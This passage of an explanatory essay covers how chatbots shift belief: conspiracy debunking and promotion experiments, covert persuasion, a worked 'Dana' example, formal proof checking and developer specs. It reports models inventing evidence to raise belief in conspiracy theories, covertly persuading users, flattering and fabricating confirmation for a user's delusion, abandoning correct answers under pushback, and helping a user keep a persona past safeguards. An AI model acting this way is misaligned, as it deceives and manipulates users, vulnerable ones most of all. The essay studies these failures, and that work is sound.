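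After the attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The model relied less on facts than it did with older theories, and more often advised caution, recommended credible sources and asked questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. After Kirk's death, when more information was available, it argued much as it did about older theories. But the evidence a model brings from outside a conversation can be out of date. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it wrongly told participants that nobody had murdered him, probably because it had learned from text written before his death.

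The lasting effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. People who had earlier argued with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a Michigan church shooting, found no such effect.

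### Raising belief in conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can lower belief in false theories more easily than raise it, as we would expect if people believed falsehoods only until somebody showed them good evidence. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rather than one they believed, rated it between 25 and 75, and talked to a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

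| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

In the first two rows, the model was allowed to invent evidence, and it could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as lower it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

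With the first model, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, which the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for a theory. Arguing for a theory led many people to think it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

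Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the fall nearly unchanged. The rise was smaller partly because in 14.8% of the conversations the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did comply, its effect was still only 64% of the ordinary model's.

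The model could mislead people with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, much like the truthful sycophant in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the ordinary model raised belief in the theory it argued for by 11.5 points, and the model instructed to be accurate raised it by 5.1 points.

Given these results, the debunking experiments show that many people will revise a belief, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad. People changed their beliefs after reading something that looked like evidence, which they could not check during the conversation. They also rated the case for a theory as slightly stronger than the case against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), more informative and no more biased. Debunking made their beliefs more accurate because the model supplied mostly true facts.

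In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, and all three could also lower it substantially. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points even when the model was told to raise it. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but developers have since released successors to all four models, so this experiment can't establish which current models do.

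The same experiment found a difference between what people believed and what they would post. The share of people who would publish a social media post supporting a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. That share rose by less than nine points with any of the models after they heard the case for it.

After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them and had a second model rebut its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant who talked to the ordinary GPT-4o began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. Swings like this suggest that some ratings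 partly reflect whichever argument came last. The two-month follow-up shows that a debunked belief can stay lower, but nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them immediately.

It is less clear whether a chatbot can strengthen a view someone already holds. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which a model was instructed to weaken or strengthen a person's own view on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they increased it. This conflicts with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their political attitudes. Dana began her week undecided, like the participants who rated their theory near 50, so at first she was closer to them than to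 someone with a settled political opinion.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In all these experiments, researchers had people discuss a chosen topic with a model that argued about it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared such a conversation with more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

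The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But adjusting for this only doubled the estimate, to 0.068. People with more openings for the subject had over twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when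 a chatbot argued openly.

Timing may explain some of the gap, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while a passing remark could be weeks old. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject to come up within the last 24 hours, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots could sway voters. The same caution applies to debunking, for which they cite an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials on conspiracy beliefs. Those trials measured the effect of arguing with a chatbot, but few committed believers will seek out one that disagrees with them. Rabb and colleagues add that some might see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

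Dana brings up her manager herself every evening and discusses little else, so the scarcity that weakened the covert messages doesn't protect her. The attention she gives the subject is much closer to what the open argument involved than to eight weeks of passing remarks.

### How far the results apply to a coherentist trap

Firmly held beliefs that fit well with a person's other beliefs are often easier to change than they seem. Many of the believers in these experiments had probably never encountered a good answer to their particular reasons. Once they did, a substantial minority changed sides. This gives some reason to hope that a person in a coherentist trap would also respond to outside evidence.

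In the experiments, though, the model was instructed to disagree, so participants were certain to see opposing evidence. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for reality checks, it reassured him. The debunking experiments suggest that a well-argued objection might have swayed him, but they can't show how likely a chatbot is to raise one unprompted.

The sessions were also short, usually under ten minutes. Participants had formed their beliefs elsewhere, so the model had no earlier replies to defend. Nobody has tested how people respond when a model disputes a story it helped them build over several weeks. They might find the reversal impressive, or they might take it as a sign of tampering, as Torres did when the warning vanished.

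These studies also did not select people with delusions, which by definition resist contrary evidence. Results from volunteers who complete online surveys may not apply to someone in the state Torres was in.

Subject matter also makes a difference. The moon landing and the Kennedy assassination are extensively documented, so a model can answer a believer's claims from its training data. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when the public record was thin, the effect was roughly half as large as in the original experiments. This comparison is rough because the models and participants also differed. Still, the model lowered belief partly by pointing out how little anyone knew, which it could also do for Dana.

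But there is no public record of her private affairs. A model that argued against her theory without seeing the meeting agendas or her old messages could question her reasoning and offer another explanation, but it would have almost no facts about her case to use, much like the model that had to persuade people without evidence.

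## How a model should bring in outside evidence

A chatbot can't find out what Dana's manager intends, but it can make Dana more likely to find out for herself. It can sort her claims, offer another explanation and ask what would change her mind. These steps add no outside evidence, but they can show her that she needs some, which a test, a search or a colleague can then supply.

### Working with what the user has said

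After a few evenings of conversation, the user and the chatbot may both have lost track of who first said what. The chatbot can help by marking where each claim came from. It could tell Dana that she reported her manager's request for the files, that "handover" is an interpretation of that request, and that the chatbot itself first mentioned a pattern in her life. Dana would then find it harder to count the handover as evidence in addition to the request.

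Marking claims doesn't test them, though, so Dana could agree with every label and stay just as sure. It can also fail in very long conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the public document on how the company's models should behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens such conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material. Users may not know which parts the model still has. Dana's plain report of the events came first, so it could be dropped while later interpretations of it remain.

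The chatbot can also offer an alternative explanation. It should first ask what else is going on, because Dana didn't think her holiday was worth mentioning. Rejecting a weak alternative can make her own theory look stronger. If she is upset, the alternative may also sound like a polite way of saying she is imagining things.

A model that argues for a story it has no reason to believe isn't lying if it does so openly, like a person playing devil's advocate. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The chatbot only has to make clear that it is suggesting the holiday story and doesn't know whether it is true.

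Asking what would count against a belief is a quick way to find out whether it is self-sealing. If Dana can't name anything, she has reason to suspect that her theory is, and the chatbot hasn't had to contradict her. The question works best before the evidence arrives, because afterward she can reinterpret whatever turns up. She could still give a sensible answer and not act on it, or name something that will never happen, such as a written apology from her manager.

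### Finding something new

A good test could support either story, and its results are much more likely under one than under the other. Suppose the agendas of the two meetings would concern Dana's holiday 80% of the time if the manager is only arranging cover, and 4% of the time if she is pushing Dana out. Agendas about the holiday would favor the rival story 20 to 1, lowering Dana's confidence in her fear from 32%, where it stood after her colleague's remark and the chatbot's agreement, to about 2%. Agendas about anything else would favor her fear by 96 to 20, or 4.8 to 1, and raise her confidence from 32% to 69%.

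By comparison, Dana would learn very little from seeing whether the manager is friendly tomorrow. If a manager who wants her gone would be friendly 70% of the time and any other manager 80%, a friendly greeting would lower her confidence that the manager wants her gone only from 32% to 29%.

The user should be able to see a test's result without the chatbot's help, because a chatbot can make one up. ChatGPT made up a result that seemed to confirm Allan Brooks's theory. Some tests can also do harm. If Dana confronted her manager in front of the team, she might damage a sound relationship. A model should never suggest a test that would put someone in danger if the belief turned out to be false.

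The way a model searches affects what it finds. If it looks up "signs my manager wants me to quit", it will find plenty. It should word the search so that someone with the opposite view would accept it as fair, for example "reasons people get left off meeting invitations". It could run the search without access to the conversation or stored memories. It could also decide in advance how many results to read, then report on all of them, including the uninteresting ones.

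Looking only for sources that contradict the user would also be a mistake. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths studied, examples from a list fixed in advance worked about twice as well as examples chosen to contradict the participant.

Even a fair search can mislead, because people write about some events online more than others. People who missed a meeting because of a clerical mistake, for example, rarely write articles about it. For a private question like Dana's, a search can at best give her a better idea of how common each explanation is.

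That leaves people who can check, such as a colleague for Dana, a mathematician for Brooks, or a doctor for someone who hasn't slept in three days. They can know things that never entered the chat and notice changes that the person doesn't report. But Brooks's best friend encouraged him after seeing only a screenshot, and most of the experts he wrote to didn't reply. The chatbot can reduce the first problem by suggesting an open question. The colleague's answer might depend on Dana's theory if Dana asks, "Is she trying to get rid of me?", but it won't if she asks, "What are those meetings about?"

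### Dana's first evening again

Suppose Dana has just told the chatbot about the invitations, the curt email and the files, and asked whether she is reading too much into them.

"That sounds like an unsettling week," it replies. "Your manager may be unhappy with you, but nothing you've described settles it. Is anything else coming up at work, like a reorganization or time off?"

Dana writes that she'll be away for two weeks next month, though she doesn't see how that's relevant. The request for her files is obviously for a handover.

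"She asked for the files," the chatbot answers. "Calling it a handover is an interpretation. It might be right, but someone covering your holiday would need the files too, and the meetings could be about those two weeks. I don't know which it is. If it were only holiday cover, what would you expect to find?"

Dana thinks about this and says the meetings would be about her projects during those weeks. She asks whether the chatbot could look it up.

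"I can search for common reasons people get left off invitations, but that won't tell us about your case. Someone who was invited would know. I'd ask them what the meetings are about before mentioning what you're afraid of. If they say it's something else, your worry deserves more weight, and we can talk about what to do."

"You don't know her," Dana writes. "I do."

"That's true, and you may have noticed something I can't see. But you also knew her this morning, when you weren't sure. I haven't given you any new information about her since then."

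The next day a colleague tells Dana that the meetings are about covering her projects and that he thought she knew. The chatbot replies that this fits the holiday story much better. It adds that the colleague's remark doesn't explain the curt email, though the email may not need much explanation.

If the colleague had looked uncomfortable and changed the subject, the same conversation would have left Dana more worried, and rightly so. The chatbot would not have had to retract anything, because it had never told her that her fear was false.

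If she writes the next evening that people always discard her, the chatbot can ask her to list her close friendships and jobs and say how each one ended or is going now. It should ask for the whole list before suggesting any pattern. It can then let her decide what the losses mean.

### Machine-checked proof

In 2025, "a chatbot can't have found this" would have been a fair first reply to Brooks. It no longer is, because AI now proves major theorems, including some that mathematicians had pursued for decades. A model that dismissed every user with a surprising proof would sometimes be wrong, and checking the proof is a much better way to decide.

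Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The user or a model first defines every term and states the theorem exactly. The proof must then derive the theorem from those definitions and a few basic axioms. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. The kernel doesn't process the conversation that produced the proof, so enthusiasm in the chat can't affect whether it accepts the proof.

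Someone has to run the check, because a chatbot can write "Lean has verified your theorem" without having run Lean. Users can run the Lean file on their own computer, or look at the output if the chatbot has a tool that runs Lean. They should also check the file for gaps. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, though it gives a warning, and it lets them add their own axioms, one of which could be the conclusion itself.

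A person must also check that the formal statement says what the user means. Imagine that Brooks's chatbot had defined an "emergent" encryption scheme and proved this theorem:

$$\forall s\ \big(\text{Emergent}(s) \rightarrow \text{Breakable}(s)\big)$$

The theorem is that every emergent encryption scheme is breakable. If the definition of "emergent" contains a hidden contradiction, no scheme satisfies it, and the theorem is true only because there are no emergent schemes. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but Brooks would learn nothing from it about the encryption that protects a bank.

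Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 breakthroughs that users bring to a chatbot is real, and that half of the real ones come with a proof that Lean accepts. If Lean also accepts a proof for one in a million false breakthroughs, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 500,000, and an accepted breakthrough is about 98% likely to be real. But suppose that for one in 100 false breakthroughs, the chatbot proves a formal statement that doesn't mean what the user thinks. The ratio is then 50, and an accepted breakthrough is only about 0.5% likely to be real. A mathematician can remove most of that doubt by reading only the definitions and the statement, not the proof.

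Just trying to write the statement can expose a problem. Someone who has to define "emerge" in "Numbers emerge over time" may find that the sentence contains no claim to prove, even though it sounds deep in a chat.

Lean can't check whether a levitation machine works or whether a government agency is watching someone, but other checks can still be independent of the chat. To test whether Brooks could break encryption, a friend could have encrypted a short message, kept the key, and seen whether Brooks's program recovered the message.

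### Why the timing matters

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a naive user starts out 50% confident and treats each confirmation from the chatbot as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose she then takes a test that favors the rival story 20 to 1. Her odds after $n$ net confirmations and the test are

$$\frac{1.5^{\,n}}{20}$$

| Net confirmations before the test | Confidence before the test | Confidence after the test |
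|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 69% | 10% |
| 7 | 94% | 46% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% |

The same test result that almost eliminates the user's belief after two confirmations leaves it quite strong after twelve. With eight or more confirmations, she still considers the belief more likely than not, even though the result should have been decisive.

Under Bayes's theorem, however, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probability. A user who took the test after two confirmations and then received ten more would also end up at 87%. So an early test helps only if it changes what happens next. It usually should, since someone who is 10% confident will probably stop asking about the idea. If she continues, she will mostly state the opposite opinion, which a sycophantic chatbot will then confirm.

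People also resist a late test more. At 99% confidence, Dana might not bother to ask a colleague. If she did, she might suspect the colleague of protecting the manager. Suppose the colleague would mention holiday cover 80% of the time if it were true and 4% of the time if it weren't, but Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague would lie to protect a scheming manager. Hearing about holiday cover would then favor the rival story by only about 6 to 1, and if she heard it after twelve confirmations, she would still be 96% confident.

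Late in a conversation, a chatbot can do more to correct a user's belief by admitting where the earlier support came from than by offering new evidence. The user with twelve confirmations is still at 87% after one independent test, and a second test of the same strength would bring her to 24%. But if she recognizes that the confirmations only repeated her own opinion and should never have counted, she goes back to even odds, and the test she has already taken brings her to 5%. The chatbot may have to say plainly that its own replies were part of the problem.

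### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. A model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

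*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes new text in which OpenAI asks the model to look beyond what a user wants right now and consider what they might think after learning more, noticing consequences they had missed, or taking time to reflect. One example is a person who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such points, but it must not treat its guess about what the person would eventually decide as their actual decision. Dana's chatbot could therefore point out that she hasn't asked anyone about the meetings, but it couldn't settle the matter for her.

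Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Dana's case is hard because her fear is reasonable, she wants sympathy, and no single sympathetic reply would do her much harm.

Two earlier changes are more specific. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company extended its self-harm guidance to delusions and mania, asking models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. It also added a rule about respecting people's ties to the real world. This rule is at the "root" level, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one implied whenever Dana writes "handover".

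Mowshowitz observes that the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models puts more weight on character and virtue, and less on rules, than OpenAI's document does. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that the document advises Claude on difficult tradeoffs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. An online summary by hugobowne, *Claude’s Constitution*, lists being calibrated (no more confident than the evidence allows), avoiding manipulation, and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers so as not to displease someone. Anthropic also regards excessive caution as a real risk, so a Claude model that only referred Dana to a therapist would fall short of this standard too.

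Both companies acknowledge that these documents describe their aims. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to its ideals and promises openness about the differences, for example in the system cards for new models.

### How models do in tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most detailed figures from a developer. More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing model answers, rating replies or giving advice. OpenAI then tested an updated GPT-5 on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

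| Measure, for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations | 92% of replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
| Estimate from recent real use | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the standard |

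In the automated test, the share of failures fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, but they compared the update with a different model than the test did, so the two results don't conflict. Still, a company that trains a model to a detailed standard and then has a program score it by that standard should expect a high score. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time across the three areas OpenAI studied, so a model can't satisfy all of them on every reply.

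OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but only for self-harm and suicide. It gave no such figure for delusions, which often develop over weeks. In May 2026 OpenAI described a way for ChatGPT to recognize risks that become clear only over time, but this too covered only self-harm and harm to others.

Outside researchers have built their own tests. In 2025, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues released psychosis-bench, which has 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion develops over 12 turns. They tested eight then-current models, which offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one and offered none in 51 of the 128 conversations. The models did worse when the script only hinted at the delusion. Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech, has one model play a suggestible user for 20 turns while another scores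 the replies. Unlike a script, a simulated user can respond to what the chatbot writes, but neither test shows whether a reply would help a real person.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its later GPT-5 models had overall Model Spec compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. But newer models still showed typical spiral behavior in *DelusionEval*. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, argues that it is largely unclear how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

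A model that offers outside evidence also has to stand by it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a test, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, in which researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using plain disagreement, a false claim of expertise and invented evidence. Only ChatGPT gave in. It stopped correcting him when he posed as a scientist. Dana's "You don't know her, I do" is a mild version of the same pressure.

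Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* reports on a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But the tendency to agree with users grew stronger. The sources a current model finds will therefore usually exist, but users still need to ask how it chose them.

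### Autonomy and authority

Dana is an adult who asked for an opinion about her week, and she might resent a chatbot that keeps sending her off to check things. OpenAI likewise warns that a model that privately decides what people really want undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Users had already reacted strongly in September 2025, when the company began switching emotional conversations to a different model partway through. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active only if they asked, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reposted by Willison (2025).

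Suggesting a question for a colleague is different from that, because Dana can see the suggestion and ignore it, and she gains an option without losing any. Most people who wonder whether their job is at risk would also want to know about an easy way to find out. If she writes that tonight she only wants to complain, the chatbot can listen and be kind about how the week felt without telling her that her theory is true.

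How hard a chatbot presses should depend on what the person is about to do. While Dana is only worrying, one clear mention of the unasked question is enough. If she is about to resign, the chatbot should raise it again, and if someone plans to stop taking prescribed medicine, as Eugene Torres did, it should be much firmer. Otherwise it has little reason to repeat itself, because a chatbot's repeated objections are no better as evidence than its repeated agreement.

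The model may also be wrong. Suppose the manager really is pushing Dana out, and the chatbot assures her that it's only holiday cover. She could lose weeks she might have spent looking for another job. This is a good reason for models to suggest ways to check a belief more readily than they give verdicts. The colleague's answer doesn't depend on the chatbot's interpretation, so a mistaken chatbot does little harm by suggesting that Dana ask him. When a model states a fact, it should give the source and its date, since models have confidently denied events that happened after their training.

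A harder problem is that the model chooses the sources. If millions of people ask the same model about the same dispute, the way it selects sources affects all of them in the same direction, which no single friend or librarian could do. Ignoring the user's opinion when searching prevents flattery, but the selection still isn't neutral because the model and the search engine have their own biases. Models can at least tell users what search rule they used and what they looked for but didn't find, so that users can repeat the search elsewhere. This won't remove the bias, but it gives other people a chance to detect it.

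Some people who believe unpopular things are right. A chatbot that checked every claim against official statements would not have helped the activists who correctly suspected the FBI of infiltrating their groups. The methods here don't require a model to side with the majority. It can ask an activist what documents would exist if the suspicion were true, and who might have them, just as it asks Dana about the agendas. A true belief has a good chance of holding up under such questions and ending up better supported. The methods are harder on people who can't get the evidence they need, perhaps because someone has destroyed it. A model should tell them that the question remains open, and not treat the lack of proof as a refutation.

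### When the user may be psychotic

Contradicting a person during a psychosis could frighten them or convince them that the chatbot has turned against them. Torres's chatbot explained a warning away for him, and a frightened person could explain one away without help.

OpenAI published an example of the reply it wants when a user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply first acknowledges that the user is scared, then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It accepts that what the user saw in the sky may be unexplained, suggests calming exercises such as slow breathing, and recommends talking to a professional, a doctor or a trusted friend.

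The sample denies one impossible claim and leaves the rest alone. It doesn't offer another explanation for the aircraft or propose a way to test the belief. This seems right, because a person in this state could spend the night photographing planes while trying to test it. With Dana, the chatbot tries to find out what is true, but here it should first try to get the person calm and in touch with someone who can help. The reply is less convincing near the end, where it encourages the user to keep talking to the chatbot, because hours of talking are part of the problem in many of the worst cases.

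It is also unclear how well such replies work. OpenAI measured whether replies matched its standard and whether clinicians approved of them, not whether users recovered or sought help. A model can't diagnose anyone from text, and it will sometimes treat an eccentric but healthy person as ill. It can limit the damage by responding to what it can observe, such as fear or several nights without sleep, and by not naming a disorder.

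### Users who prefer a more agreeable chatbot

If Dana's chatbot annoys her, she can easily switch to another, and people in experiments have enjoyed agreeable chatbots more. Some people try hard to keep a chatbot they like. Moore and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote it, and the user pasted the message into one new conversation after another.

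A model therefore has to consider whether the person will stay in the conversation after its reply. A gentler reply can be less persuasive to those who stay and still help more people, because fewer leave. Imagine 100 people in the early stages of a spiral. A blunt reply drives away 60 and persuades half of the remaining 40, or 20 people. A gentler one drives away only 10 and persuades 30% of the remaining 90, or 27 people. These numbers are invented, and bluntness may still be necessary in a dangerous situation.

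A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with Dana, and can still ask about the agendas, because the harm in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues came from the content of the replies, not their warmth. Developers still need to check that a friendlier model hasn't also become less accurate, since training for warmth has had that effect.

Competition is still a problem, because a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose users to one that doesn't. Published rules help a little by letting outsiders check whether companies do what they promised, and Microsoft released a rulebook in September 2026. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although many users were attached to it. But someone will probably keep offering constant agreement to people who want it, and a model can't help a user who has left. It may get only one chance to suggest asking a colleague, which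 is another reason to do so on the first evening.
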